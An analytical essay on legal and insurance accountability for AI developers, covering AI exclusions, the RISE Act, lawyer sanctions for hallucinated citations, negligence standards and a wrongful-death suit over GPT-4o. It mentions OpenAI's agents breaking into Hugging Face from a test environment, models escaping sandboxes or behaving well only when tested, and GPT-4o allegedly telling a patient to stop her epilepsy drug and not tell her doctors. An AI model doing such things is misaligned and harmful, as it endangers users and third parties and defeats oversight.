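Insurers with permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, one such insurer, has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reported in September that the standard wording had reached thousands of general liability policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, published in November, counts 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by the middle of the year but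 describes their rollout as limited. Both reports can be right, since thousands of policies may be a small part of the market.

Some of the industry is resisting AI exclusions. In October, Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Meanwhile, the Insurance Services Office is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

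### What they sell

A small market for AI insurance is also growing. The German reinsurer Munich Re agrees with a customer on an accuracy or error rate for a particular use of AI, and pays up to $50 million if the system does worse. Armilla, a specialist backed by firms at the Lloyd's of London market, sells up to $25 million of cover for inaccurate output and breaches of regulations. AIUC sells up to $50 million of cover for AI agents that meet its own safety standard, and outside testers check compliance every three months. From January 2027, the cyber insurer Cowbell will sell small businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority or act without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

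AIUC's arrangement is the closest to the theory, because customers have to meet a standard and keep passing regular tests. But most of these products cover a business's defined use of AI, which the insurer can test fairly well. It can check, for example, whether a mortgage lender's software reads documents accurately. The insurer learns much less from these tests about how the underlying model would behave with more freedom. Policy wording can also exclude the strangest failures. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose owners can't explain them, which, read literally, could exclude every frontier model.

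AI developers can't buy nearly enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks in late 2025. Insurance didn't cover all of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of coverage but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth."

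Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in October, when it filed to go public. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company as saying that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

CSIS quotes the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect worries about whether AI is insurable to prove "exaggerated or unwarranted" because a separate market for AI cover will develop, as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about cover for everyday errors. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, did so without making its customers much safer.

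### Does refusing cover deter anyone?

Insurers can stop a dangerous activity by refusing to cover it, if someone else requires the insurance. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil. Insurers had a similar effect unintentionally when they withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Large building projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without it.

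Nobody requires AI developers to be insured in the way that the port or the bank does. Developers have kept releasing models with insurance that covers far less than their possible liabilities. Investors don't seem to insist on cover either. Bloomberg Law notes that Anthropic's share sale reportedly drew orders for six times the shares available, despite the warning about insurance.

In theory, going without insurance makes a large developer more careful, because it has to pay claims itself. But it also loses the outside inspection an insurer could provide. Excluding a risk from coverage doesn't replace that inspection, because the exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies and so gives neither a reason to improve.

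The exclusions mostly affect deployers anyway. Suppose a small clinic's AI agent causes a patient $5 million of harm, and the clinic has $1 million and no insurance for the harm (invented figures). The patient will be $4 million short unless she also wins a case against the developer. If the clinic pays and then tries to recover the money from the developer, its contract may limit the developer's liability to a year's fees, as OpenAI's standard business terms do.

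Some deployers will stop using AI instead, which is CSIS's main worry. Lost sales could push developers to offer safer models or better terms. But CSIS reports that even large companies accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from. So far, the withdrawal of cover seems more likely to leave victims without compensation than to make developers change their models.

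### Making developers buy insurance

A government could make insurance a condition of releasing a powerful model. Weil's proposal would do this, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's. The requirement would need strong liability rules alongside it. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a draft state policy report, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that doesn't expect to owe damages has nothing to insure.

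Trout warns that, unless the rules prevented it, large developers would meet an insurance mandate by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive would comply with the mandate but would not be independent of the company it was supposed to check, so he would ban captives of this kind. He would also limit the mandate to catastrophic risks.

If no insurer would cover those risks, requiring developers to insure against them would amount to a ban on new frontier models. In that case, Trout would make insurers offer the cover together through a joint pool, as they do for some nuclear risks. This avoids the ban, but a pool that has to offer cover to everyone can't easily turn away a reckless developer. It would have to use premiums and conditions to encourage care, and Shavell points out that this requires the insurer to be able to observe how much care a company takes.

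Insurers could learn more if developers had to report their failures. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require these reports, along with audits and tests, although they admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. CSIS proposes a confidential reporting system for routine incidents, modeled on the one that pilots use to report near misses, and a compulsory system for severe harm. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private certifiers for AI, provided funding for the think tank's research, but critics of insurance also support the idea of a shared database.

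Confidentiality would be important for incident reporting. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested in the autumn that insurers might in some circumstances deny executives personal liability cover over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That threat could make executives fix such problems faster, but it could also make them prefer not to receive the reports. Even with complete reporting, insurers would learn mainly about failures that someone had noticed. Those reports could help them price chatbot errors and break-ins by AI agents within a few years, but there would be no incidents to report for a model whose misalignment was hidden.

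## Does holding professionals responsible put pressure on the developers whose AI they use?

Doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI tools every day, so they may notice mistakes that an insurer would miss. They also have a reason to care about those mistakes. A lawyer, for example, is responsible for the brief she files even if a chatbot wrote it, and she can lose her license over errors in it.

Supporters of professional accountability hope that holding a lawyer responsible for her work will also improve the chatbot she uses. She would check its output and stop paying for tools that keep getting things wrong, so developers would compete to sell her a more reliable one, even if nobody sued them or told them how to train their models.

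### How the pressure is supposed to reach the developer

Suppose 1,000 clinics use an AI tool that reads scans, and its mistakes cause $30 million of harm a year (all figures are invented). The developer could halve that harm by spending $10 million a year. If the clinics pay for all the harm through malpractice claims, the safer tool would save each clinic $15,000 a year. The developer could raise its annual price by $12,000 per clinic and collect $12 million, which is $2 million more than the improvement costs. So the developer would make the tool safer even if patients could sue only the clinics.

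But the clinics will pay more only if they can tell that the tool has improved. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, compare AI legal services to a used-car market in which buyers can't recognize a good car, so sellers have little reason to offer one. They focus mostly on people who can't afford a lawyer, but they think even sophisticated users may struggle to evaluate an AI's legal advice. Small differences are especially hard to see. If a lawyer checks 100 citations from each of two tools, one with a 2% error rate and the other with a 1% rate, she should find on average two errors from the first and one from the second, so luck could easily make the worse tool look better.

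To put pressure on a developer, professionals also need to be able to switch to another developer's model. Many of the tools they can buy run on models from the same few developers, so a law firm that changes its software may end up with the same model.

The pressure also depends on how much of the harm professionals pay for. If only 40% of the harm in the example led to malpractice payments, the better tool would save the clinics $6 million, so they wouldn't pay $10 million for it. The true share in medicine is probably lower, since few injuries lead to payment.

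Harm to strangers is a bigger problem for professional accountability. A client can fire a careless lawyer, but Hugging Face had no professional relationship with anyone involved when OpenAI's agents broke in. The agents were in OpenAI's own test environment, so no doctor or lawyer was checking their work.

### What the RISE Act would trade

The *RISE Act of 2025* (S. 2081), which U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025, is the clearest bill built on this idea. It would leave professionals responsible for how they use AI. Developers who publish information about a model would get immunity from lawsuits over its errors in professional work.

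The bill defines a learned professional as someone with specialized training and a license or similar authorization, who owes clients a duty of care and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". Doctors and lawyers clearly qualify, while most programmers and managers don't. A lawyer who files whatever a chatbot writes may not qualify, because she isn't exercising independent judgment. If courts read the definition that way, the developer would lose its immunity when professionals used its AI carelessly.

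To get the immunity, a developer must publish two documents before it deploys the product. The first, a model card, describes the sources of the training data, how the developer tested the model, how well the model performed, and its intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The card has to follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. This could push developers toward the most informative card, but if all the leading developers published vague cards, another vague one might be enough.

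The second document is the model specification, which describes how the developer intends the model to behave. It includes the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's question, which the user normally can't see), any "constitution" of principles the developer used in training, and the developer's guidance to people who rated the model's answers. A doctor could use the specification to check whether the developer intended a strange answer. Courts might also use it as evidence of what the developer had promised.

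The developer may black out trade secrets, but only those unrelated to safety, and it has to justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it can fail.

The developer has 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new type of failure. Under the text, a developer that misses the deadline loses immunity under this clause only if the missing update causes harm after the deadline. The technology news site VentureBeat (2025) described a stricter rule, in which a developer who missed the deadline would lose its protection.

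The immunity covers false, misleading or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could have expected to cause harm, and failures at tasks the developer says the product can do. It overrides state law. It doesn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation, or any use outside professional work.

The bill sets no minimum level of accuracy. A developer could publish a model card showing that its tool gets a third of legal questions wrong, and still be immune when a lawyer's client lost a case because of the tool's mistakes. The bill also doesn't require any agency to check the documents in advance, so after somebody sued, a court would presumably have to decide whether they were good enough.

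In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office argued that developers currently face lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that the rules differ by state. Lummis denied that the bill "create[s] blanket immunity" and said the required disclosures would help professionals make informed choices. Disclosure is a reasonable answer to the used-car problem. If it let the clinics in the example recognize the better tool, the developer would make the improvement even without being liable itself.

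The pressure on developers depends largely on whether the documents contain what a clinic needs to know. A model card must include performance metrics, but the bill doesn't specify which ones. A clinic could learn little from a high score on a medical exam about how often the tool misses small tumors in elderly patients.

The main objection is that the bill gives professionals paperwork and removes the only other party that could share the damages. It doesn't increase a doctor's duty of care, but a doctor who is partly at fault could no longer count on the developer to pay its part. Patients could be even worse off. If the tool misses a tumor that a competent doctor would also have missed, the doctor wasn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient gets nothing. As AI tools improve, more of their remaining mistakes will be ones that a competent doctor wouldn't catch. Nobody would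 have to compensate patients for those mistakes, so liability would put no pressure on developers to prevent them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose nonprofit AI Futures Project advised Lummis's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill because it encouraged transparency. According to VentureBeat, he worried that companies would redact too much, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability instead. The last problem affects transparency more than accountability, because a developer that keeps its specification secret can still be sued.

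In July 2026, PolicySoup's legislative tracking page *RISE Act of 2025* still listed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, with no recorded activity. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* listed no companion bill in June 2026. The immunity was supposed to take effect in December 2025, and the bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

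Some in Congress want to move in the opposite direction. In October 2026, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, the bill could make both the companies that build AI agents and the businesses that run them civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

### Contracts that leave the customer responsible

Developers' contracts already give them much of the protection that the RISE Act would. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the business customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for deciding whether an output suits their purpose and where a human should review it. Anthropic provides the outputs "as is" and limits its liability, even for claims of negligence and strict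 product liability, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

A law firm that pays $50,000 a year for a tool could therefore recover at most $50,000 if the tool's mistake costs the firm $5 million. The firm might recover less, because the terms also exclude indirect losses such as lost business.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, apply the same approach to particular professions. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information and use their own professional judgment about patients. Under a separate clause, OpenAI's services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. People who use OpenAI's agents are responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them appropriately.

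In theory, developers could still face pressure under contracts that leave customers with all the risk, because those customers have more reason to be choosy. The clinics in the example would pay more for a better tool if they could recognize it. The pressure doesn't reach developers when customers can't judge quality or can't go elsewhere. A warranty would help customers judge quality, because a developer that promised to pay for its tool's mistakes would be showing confidence in the tool. But Reworked, a workplace technology publication, reports that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims accuracy and typically caps damages at a year's fees, so customers will have trouble finding a developer that offers such a warranty.

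Large customers may be able to get better terms. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) says that customers often bear the risk of an agent's actions unless they negotiate heavily. Copyright is an encouraging precedent. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to defend business customers against claims that the AI's output infringes intellectual property, so developers will accept liability for some of what their models produce. If hospitals and law firms could get a similar promise about accuracy, that would be good evidence that professionals were pressuring developers.

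A contract doesn't bind people who never signed it, so an injured patient might still sue the developer. But the contract can require the customer to cover the developer's costs. In an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, customers agreed to cover OpenAI's costs from outsiders' claims related to applications the customers had built with its models. A clinic that built its own diagnostic assistant could therefore have to pay OpenAI's costs if a patient sued OpenAI. Where the RISE Act's immunity applied, the patient couldn't win that lawsuit.

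### Lawyers and the cases that never existed

If professional accountability improves AI, the effect should be easy to see in law. Lawyers have a clear duty to check the cases they cite, anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists, and judges publicly punish lawyers who fail to check.

The first famous punishment came in June 2023, when a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had used ChatGPT to oppose a motion in a suit against the airline Avianca, and their filing cited at least six cases that didn't exist. When the court asked for copies, they supplied opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. The programmer Simon Willison expected the story to spread and "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive.

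*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin, 2026) is a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,455 decisions by mid-May 2026. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) had counted 2,184 cases by October, of which 1,492 were American. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

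Sanctions clearly haven't stopped the problem, but these numbers don't prove that lawyers became more careless. More lawyers use AI each year, judges and opponents have learned what to look for, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate.

One reason may be that the usual penalty is small. Vaquill found 158 cases involving American lawyers with a payment of more than $1, and the median payment was $3,000. If checking a brief takes a lawyer two hours at $300 an hour, the check costs $600, so a $3,000 penalty alone justifies it only if an unchecked brief has at least a 20% chance of being penalized. Most lawyers presumably care more about their reputation than the money. But Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) warns that some may gamble because courts' responses vary so much, from a warning in one case to a suspension in another.

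A few penalties have been severe. The largest payment Vaquill found in a case involving an American lawyer was $110,204. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their filing. Several other courts have punished lawyers partly for covering up the mistake. This gives lawyers a reason to be honest, but it has little to do with which tool they choose.

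When a lawyer files false citations, the client can suffer more than the lawyer. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a trial. The lawyer later had to pay $38,878 in fees and costs.

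Lawyers also learn little from sanctions about which tools to avoid. The database doesn't identify the tool in about 80% of the cases involving American lawyers. Of the 117 cases where it does, about 57 involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 involve products sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. ChatGPT may appear more often because it has more users. To compare the tools, a lawyer would need to know how many briefs people had written with each.

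### Have legal AI tools become more reliable?

The best-known measurements come from Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, who tested legal research tools in 2024 and published their final study in 2025. The tools search a legal database before answering, which should make them less likely to invent things. They still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 on its own. Some of the companies had advertised their products as free of hallucinations, or invented information. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still cited the 17% to 33% range, although the models behind such tools had changed a great deal by then.

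In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI reported that three other legal research tools and ChatGPT each answered about 80% of its questions accurately. This suggests that a tool built for professionals may not be much more accurate than a good general chatbot with web access. Vals AI used different questions and scoring from the Stanford study, so the two results don't show a trend.

The Stanford results give the theory some support. Lawyers need real citations, and companies that sell to lawyers built products that made up fewer citations than GPT-4 did. But these companies already owned large legal databases, and connecting a model to one was an obvious way to make a product they could sell. They also competed partly by overstating their products' reliability, as the used-car comparison predicts.

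It would be hard to attribute any improvement since then to sanctions, because developers have tried to reduce hallucinations for all their users, most of whom will never appear before a judge. It would be better evidence if the same test, repeated each year, showed that AI improved faster on legal questions than on similar questions in fields where nobody punishes the user.

Sanctions have probably had more effect on checking. Some courts now require lawyers to certify that their citations are real, and Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker. These measures can protect courts and clients even if the underlying model doesn't change, much as a stronger sandbox can contain an agent that remains misaligned.

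Professionals who check an AI tool's output lose time to its mistakes. If replacing a false citation takes 20 minutes, a lawyer who finds six in a brief loses two hours, and she might well pay for a tool that makes only three such mistakes. A lawyer who never checks loses nothing until a judge notices the errors. Professional responsibility could therefore push developers to fix mistakes that a careful user can find. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in which 53% were invented citations, which are easy to find, and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, which take longer to find because someone has to read the case.

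A lawyer checking a model's work would learn almost nothing about hidden misalignment. A model could cite every case correctly and still try to escape from a sandbox when given a harder task. Also, about 60% of the American cases in the database involve people representing themselves, who have no license to lose and often can't recognize a bad answer.

### Could AI engineers commit malpractice?

Professional duties could instead apply directly to the people who build the models. Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that a negligence approach is useful because it focuses on the people responsible for an AI system rather than on the technology. A court would ask whether those people had been careful, and would not have to decide exactly what makes an AI system safe.

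Malpractice law usually judges professionals by the customs of their profession, whereas in ordinary negligence cases a jury can decide that a common practice was unreasonable. American courts have generally refused to treat software developers as professionals in this sense. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) argues that courts should reconsider, because software is essential, its failures can be severe, and experts disagree about how to write it safely.

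Choi values the malpractice standard because it tolerates disagreement. Two surgeons can differ on whether to operate on a bad back without either being negligent. But surgeons have to agree on a minimum, such as sterilizing their instruments, or no expert witness could tell a court what counts as incompetence.

AI engineers could probably agree on some minimum practices, such as recording what an agent does during a test and removing stolen passwords from its reach. A malpractice rule could then bring careless engineers up to the level of their peers, as national standards seem to have done for some doctors. But engineers have no such minimum for alignment, because nobody has shown which training methods reliably prevent a model from behaving well only when it is being tested. A developer could probably find a respected expert to defend almost any serious attempt at alignment. And because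 there are only a handful of frontier developers, the custom of the profession might be whatever those companies happened to do.

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi thought society could manage without AI services more easily than without other software, so it had less need to protect AI developers from liability. He also expected experts on modern AI techniques to settle on common methods more than programmers had. He therefore favored strict liability for the time being. As AI became part of everyday life, he thought courts could move to ordinary negligence where experts had agreed on a standard, and to malpractice where the work still depended on judgment.

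Licensing would give engineers something personal to lose, because an employer usually pays the damages for its employees' mistakes but can't replace a lost license. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve each model before release, as it often does for building plans, she could refuse to sign, and her employer would find it harder to overrule her. However, hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, and the engineer who signs might not understand everything the others did.

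Attempts to license software engineers have a discouraging history. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, opposed licensing in 1999 because it thought the idea was premature and wouldn't make software more reliable. The council that writes America's engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most programmers didn't need a license to work, so few had a reason to take the exam.

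A government could require AI engineers to be licensed, and the licensing exam could test whether they know how to isolate an agent or keep proper records. Testing whether they know how to align a frontier model would be much harder, because the examiners don't know how to do it either.

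## What standard do courts apply when the law sets none?

A judge can't refuse to decide a case because no legislature has written a safety rule for AI. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, a jury would probably have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done to contain its agents. It would hear what other developers do, what voluntary standards recommend, what experts think and what OpenAI had promised. Accountability based on negligence therefore still needs a standard, but a court chooses it after the accident, one case at a time.

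The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

### Custom, voluntary standards and experts

A developer that skips its industry's usual precautions will probably look careless, but a court can find it negligent even if it follows them. In March 1928, two tugs lost two barges of coal in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the storm warnings, and hardly any tug company supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because he thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

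*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force. American courts consider reasonable practice as well as common practice, so a plaintiff could cite the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), even though no general law requires developers to follow it.

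The framework tells organizations to identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI, but leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. A jury could use it to conclude that OpenAI should have tested its agents for attempts to escape, but not to decide how many escapes were too many. Kierans and colleagues want the next version to require companies to explain in writing how they traded safety against other goals. That would give courts better records to examine, but still no measured level of safety.

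Hand also had an easier case than a court judging AI developers would, because radios were cheap and everyone knew what they did. A court could similarly decide that every developer should isolate its test environments, even if none did, but it couldn't fault them all for failing to use a reliable method of alignment, because nobody has one.

Ramakrishnan suggests a rule legislatures could use to raise the standard to that of the most careful company. A developer would owe extra damages if it caused a catastrophe that it could plausibly have prevented by taking a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used. Its directors could also be personally liable. Officials would not have to know which precautions work. A developer might publicize a good precaution to make its rivals copy it, but companies could also quietly avoid being the first to adopt an expensive one.

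Experts would have to explain the precautions to the jury. Judges in federal courts and many states first check that an expert's method is reliable, for instance by asking whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong. Testimony that a sandbox was connected to the internet should pass easily. An expert would have more trouble defending an opinion that different training would have made the agents more honest, because nobody knows how often tests of a model's honesty are wrong.

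Plaintiffs may also struggle to find an expert. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testers used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to examine the models.

### Is a chatbot a product, and was there a safer one?

A plaintiff can avoid some of these questions by arguing that the model was a defective product. But Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered the question in a suit over a teenager's suicide against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that she let most of the family's claims proceed. The defendants agreed to settle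 in January 2026, before an appeals court could review her reasoning.

A month later, a California judge grouped at least eight suits against OpenAI for joint handling. The order, the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product, despite its title.

Even if courts treat models as products, product liability won't cover every harm the models cause, because it generally requires someone to have sold or distributed the product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside OpenAI's test environment, so Hugging Face would probably have to rely on negligence or some other claim.

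Where product liability applies, the plaintiff usually has to show that a safer design was available. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. For example, an engineer might testify that moving a car's fuel tank would have cost $50 (an invented figure) and prevented a fire.

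The same test is much harder to apply to a language model. A plaintiff might propose different training data, a filter on the output or a rule against certain answers. She would then need evidence that the change would have prevented the harmful conversation without making the model much less useful or causing harm elsewhere. If the problem was misalignment, proving her case would require some alignment research.

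California law favors plaintiffs more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or she can prove that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer then has to show that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury still considers whether a safer design was feasible, but any uncertainty counts against the manufacturer.

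### The complaint over Bowen Wan's death

On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), Wan was about to lose her job and worried that her medication was affecting her speech. The complaint alleges that in January GPT-4o drew up a schedule that cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days and recommended not telling her doctors. She took her last dose around February 10 and died about two days later. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

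The suit accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and practicing medicine without a license. No court had ruled on the allegations when City News Service published *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said its newer models are better at recognizing when someone may need urgent help.

The family's most unusual argument uses OpenAI's own Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every rule has a level of authority. Users and businesses that build on a model can override many of the defaults, but not the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, refusing to reproduce copyrighted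 text is a firm rule, while the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority.

The family contends that OpenAI, which already used hard rules for other subjects, should have ruled out advice on prescription drugs just as firmly. According to the complaint, the company "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". This amounts to an argument for a safer alternative design, and the family can point to OpenAI's existing rules instead of having to invent one.

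The comparison has some weaknesses. A company can check for copied text by comparing an answer with the original. It is harder to separate a dangerous medication plan from useful information, such as what to do after missing a dose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible, so OpenAI could argue that giving the medical rule lower authority was a deliberate balance. A model also may not obey a rule just because it is at the top of a list, so the family would need evidence that moving the medical rule would have changed what GPT-4o told Wan.

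The level of the medical rule also matters. According to IBTimes UK, the family argues that users could override it. But the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rule against regulated advice in an early 2025 version at the "developer level", which a business building on the model could override but an ordinary user generally couldn't. If the rule was still at that level in January 2026, GPT-4o may have broken it, in which case a higher level might not have helped.

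A newer model might be a better example of a safer design. EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* describes an October 2025 OpenAI report that found GPT-5 handled conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance more safely. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in the consumer app until February 13. GPT-5 was feasible, since OpenAI was already selling it, but as EURweb describes it, the report didn't include a test of whether GPT-5 was safer with patients who wanted to stop a drug.

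An expert could test that by giving both models Wan's messages many times. If GPT-4o produced a plan for stopping the drug in 60 of 100 trials and GPT-5 did so in 5 (invented figures), the jury would have good evidence of a safer alternative. The test would still be imperfect, because a model may answer differently after a long history with a user, and Wan and ChatGPT had exchanged more than 270,000 messages, according to Mint. OpenAI could also argue that she would have stopped the drug anyway.

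The claim about practicing medicine could avoid much of this. Wan's neurologist told the *New York Times* that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have amounted to malpractice, according to City News Service. A jury could compare ChatGPT's alleged advice with what a competent doctor would have said, without knowing how to train a model. But a court would first have to accept that a company can owe the duties of a doctor because its chatbot behaved like one.

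### Would lawsuits stop developers from publishing their rules?

Plaintiffs can argue that a model broke a rule in a published specification, or that it followed the rule and the rule was dangerous. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes an earlier complaint that makes the second argument, alleging that the Model Spec instructed ChatGPT to "inform - not influence" on drug use and to avoid sounding judgmental. To decide that claim, a court would have to judge whether the rule was reasonable for a chatbot.

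A developer's lawyers might therefore prefer a vague specification or none at all. Keeping the specification private would protect the developer only partly, because plaintiffs can usually demand relevant internal documents once a suit begins. But secrecy could stop a family from finding enough evidence to sue. It could also make employees reluctant to write down difficult choices, such as how to rank medical safety against users' freedom. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that liability discourages developers from investigating their models' risks.

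OpenAI has so far kept publishing its Model Spec. It released a new version in October 2025, two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, filed one of the first wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that lawsuits won't deter publication, since it concerns one company and no jury had yet used the document to award damages. The specification also has commercial value, because businesses can use it to learn what to expect from the models they pay for.

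Courts deal with a similar problem with repairs. If a landlord fixes a broken stair after someone falls, American courts generally won't let the victim use the repair to prove negligence, partly because that might discourage repairs. Virginia's courts have long been reluctant to admit a company's internal safety rules as proof of what it owed to others. Many other courts treat such rules as relevant but not decisive.

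Protecting AI specifications in the same way would encourage developers to publish them, but plaintiffs would lose some of the best evidence of what the developer thought was safe and feasible. A legislature could instead require developers to publish specifications, though developers could still write promises too vague to enforce.

### When a model acts like a human wrongdoer

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" that would let injured people get to a jury without first proving what the developer did wrong. It extends an old rule of negligence, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't explain how it had fallen, but the court didn't require him to, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

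Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, a plaintiff would have to show that a model malfunctioned and that this caused her injury. Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person did it. They could also include behavior that violates society's clear expectations of safety or the developer's own specific intentions. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to commit suicide, the judge would have to let the jury decide the case even if the family had no other evidence of carelessness.

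The jury could then find the developer negligent but wouldn't have to. The developer could still present evidence that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger version, in which the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful. He thinks even the weaker version would help considerably.

Part of the benefit is that suing costs less. Suppose a victim lost $1 million and has a 60% chance of winning (all figures are invented). If lawyers and experts cost $700,000, the case wouldn't be worth bringing. If the doctrine cut that to $300,000, the case would be worth bringing, and the developer would have a reason to offer a settlement.

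The doctrine largely removes the need for a technical standard at the start of a case. A judge can recognize fraud in a chatbot's messages without a measure of alignment. But if the developer argues that it used the best available training and tests, the jury would have to decide the technical question of whether that was enough, although it could still consider the malfunction itself as evidence.

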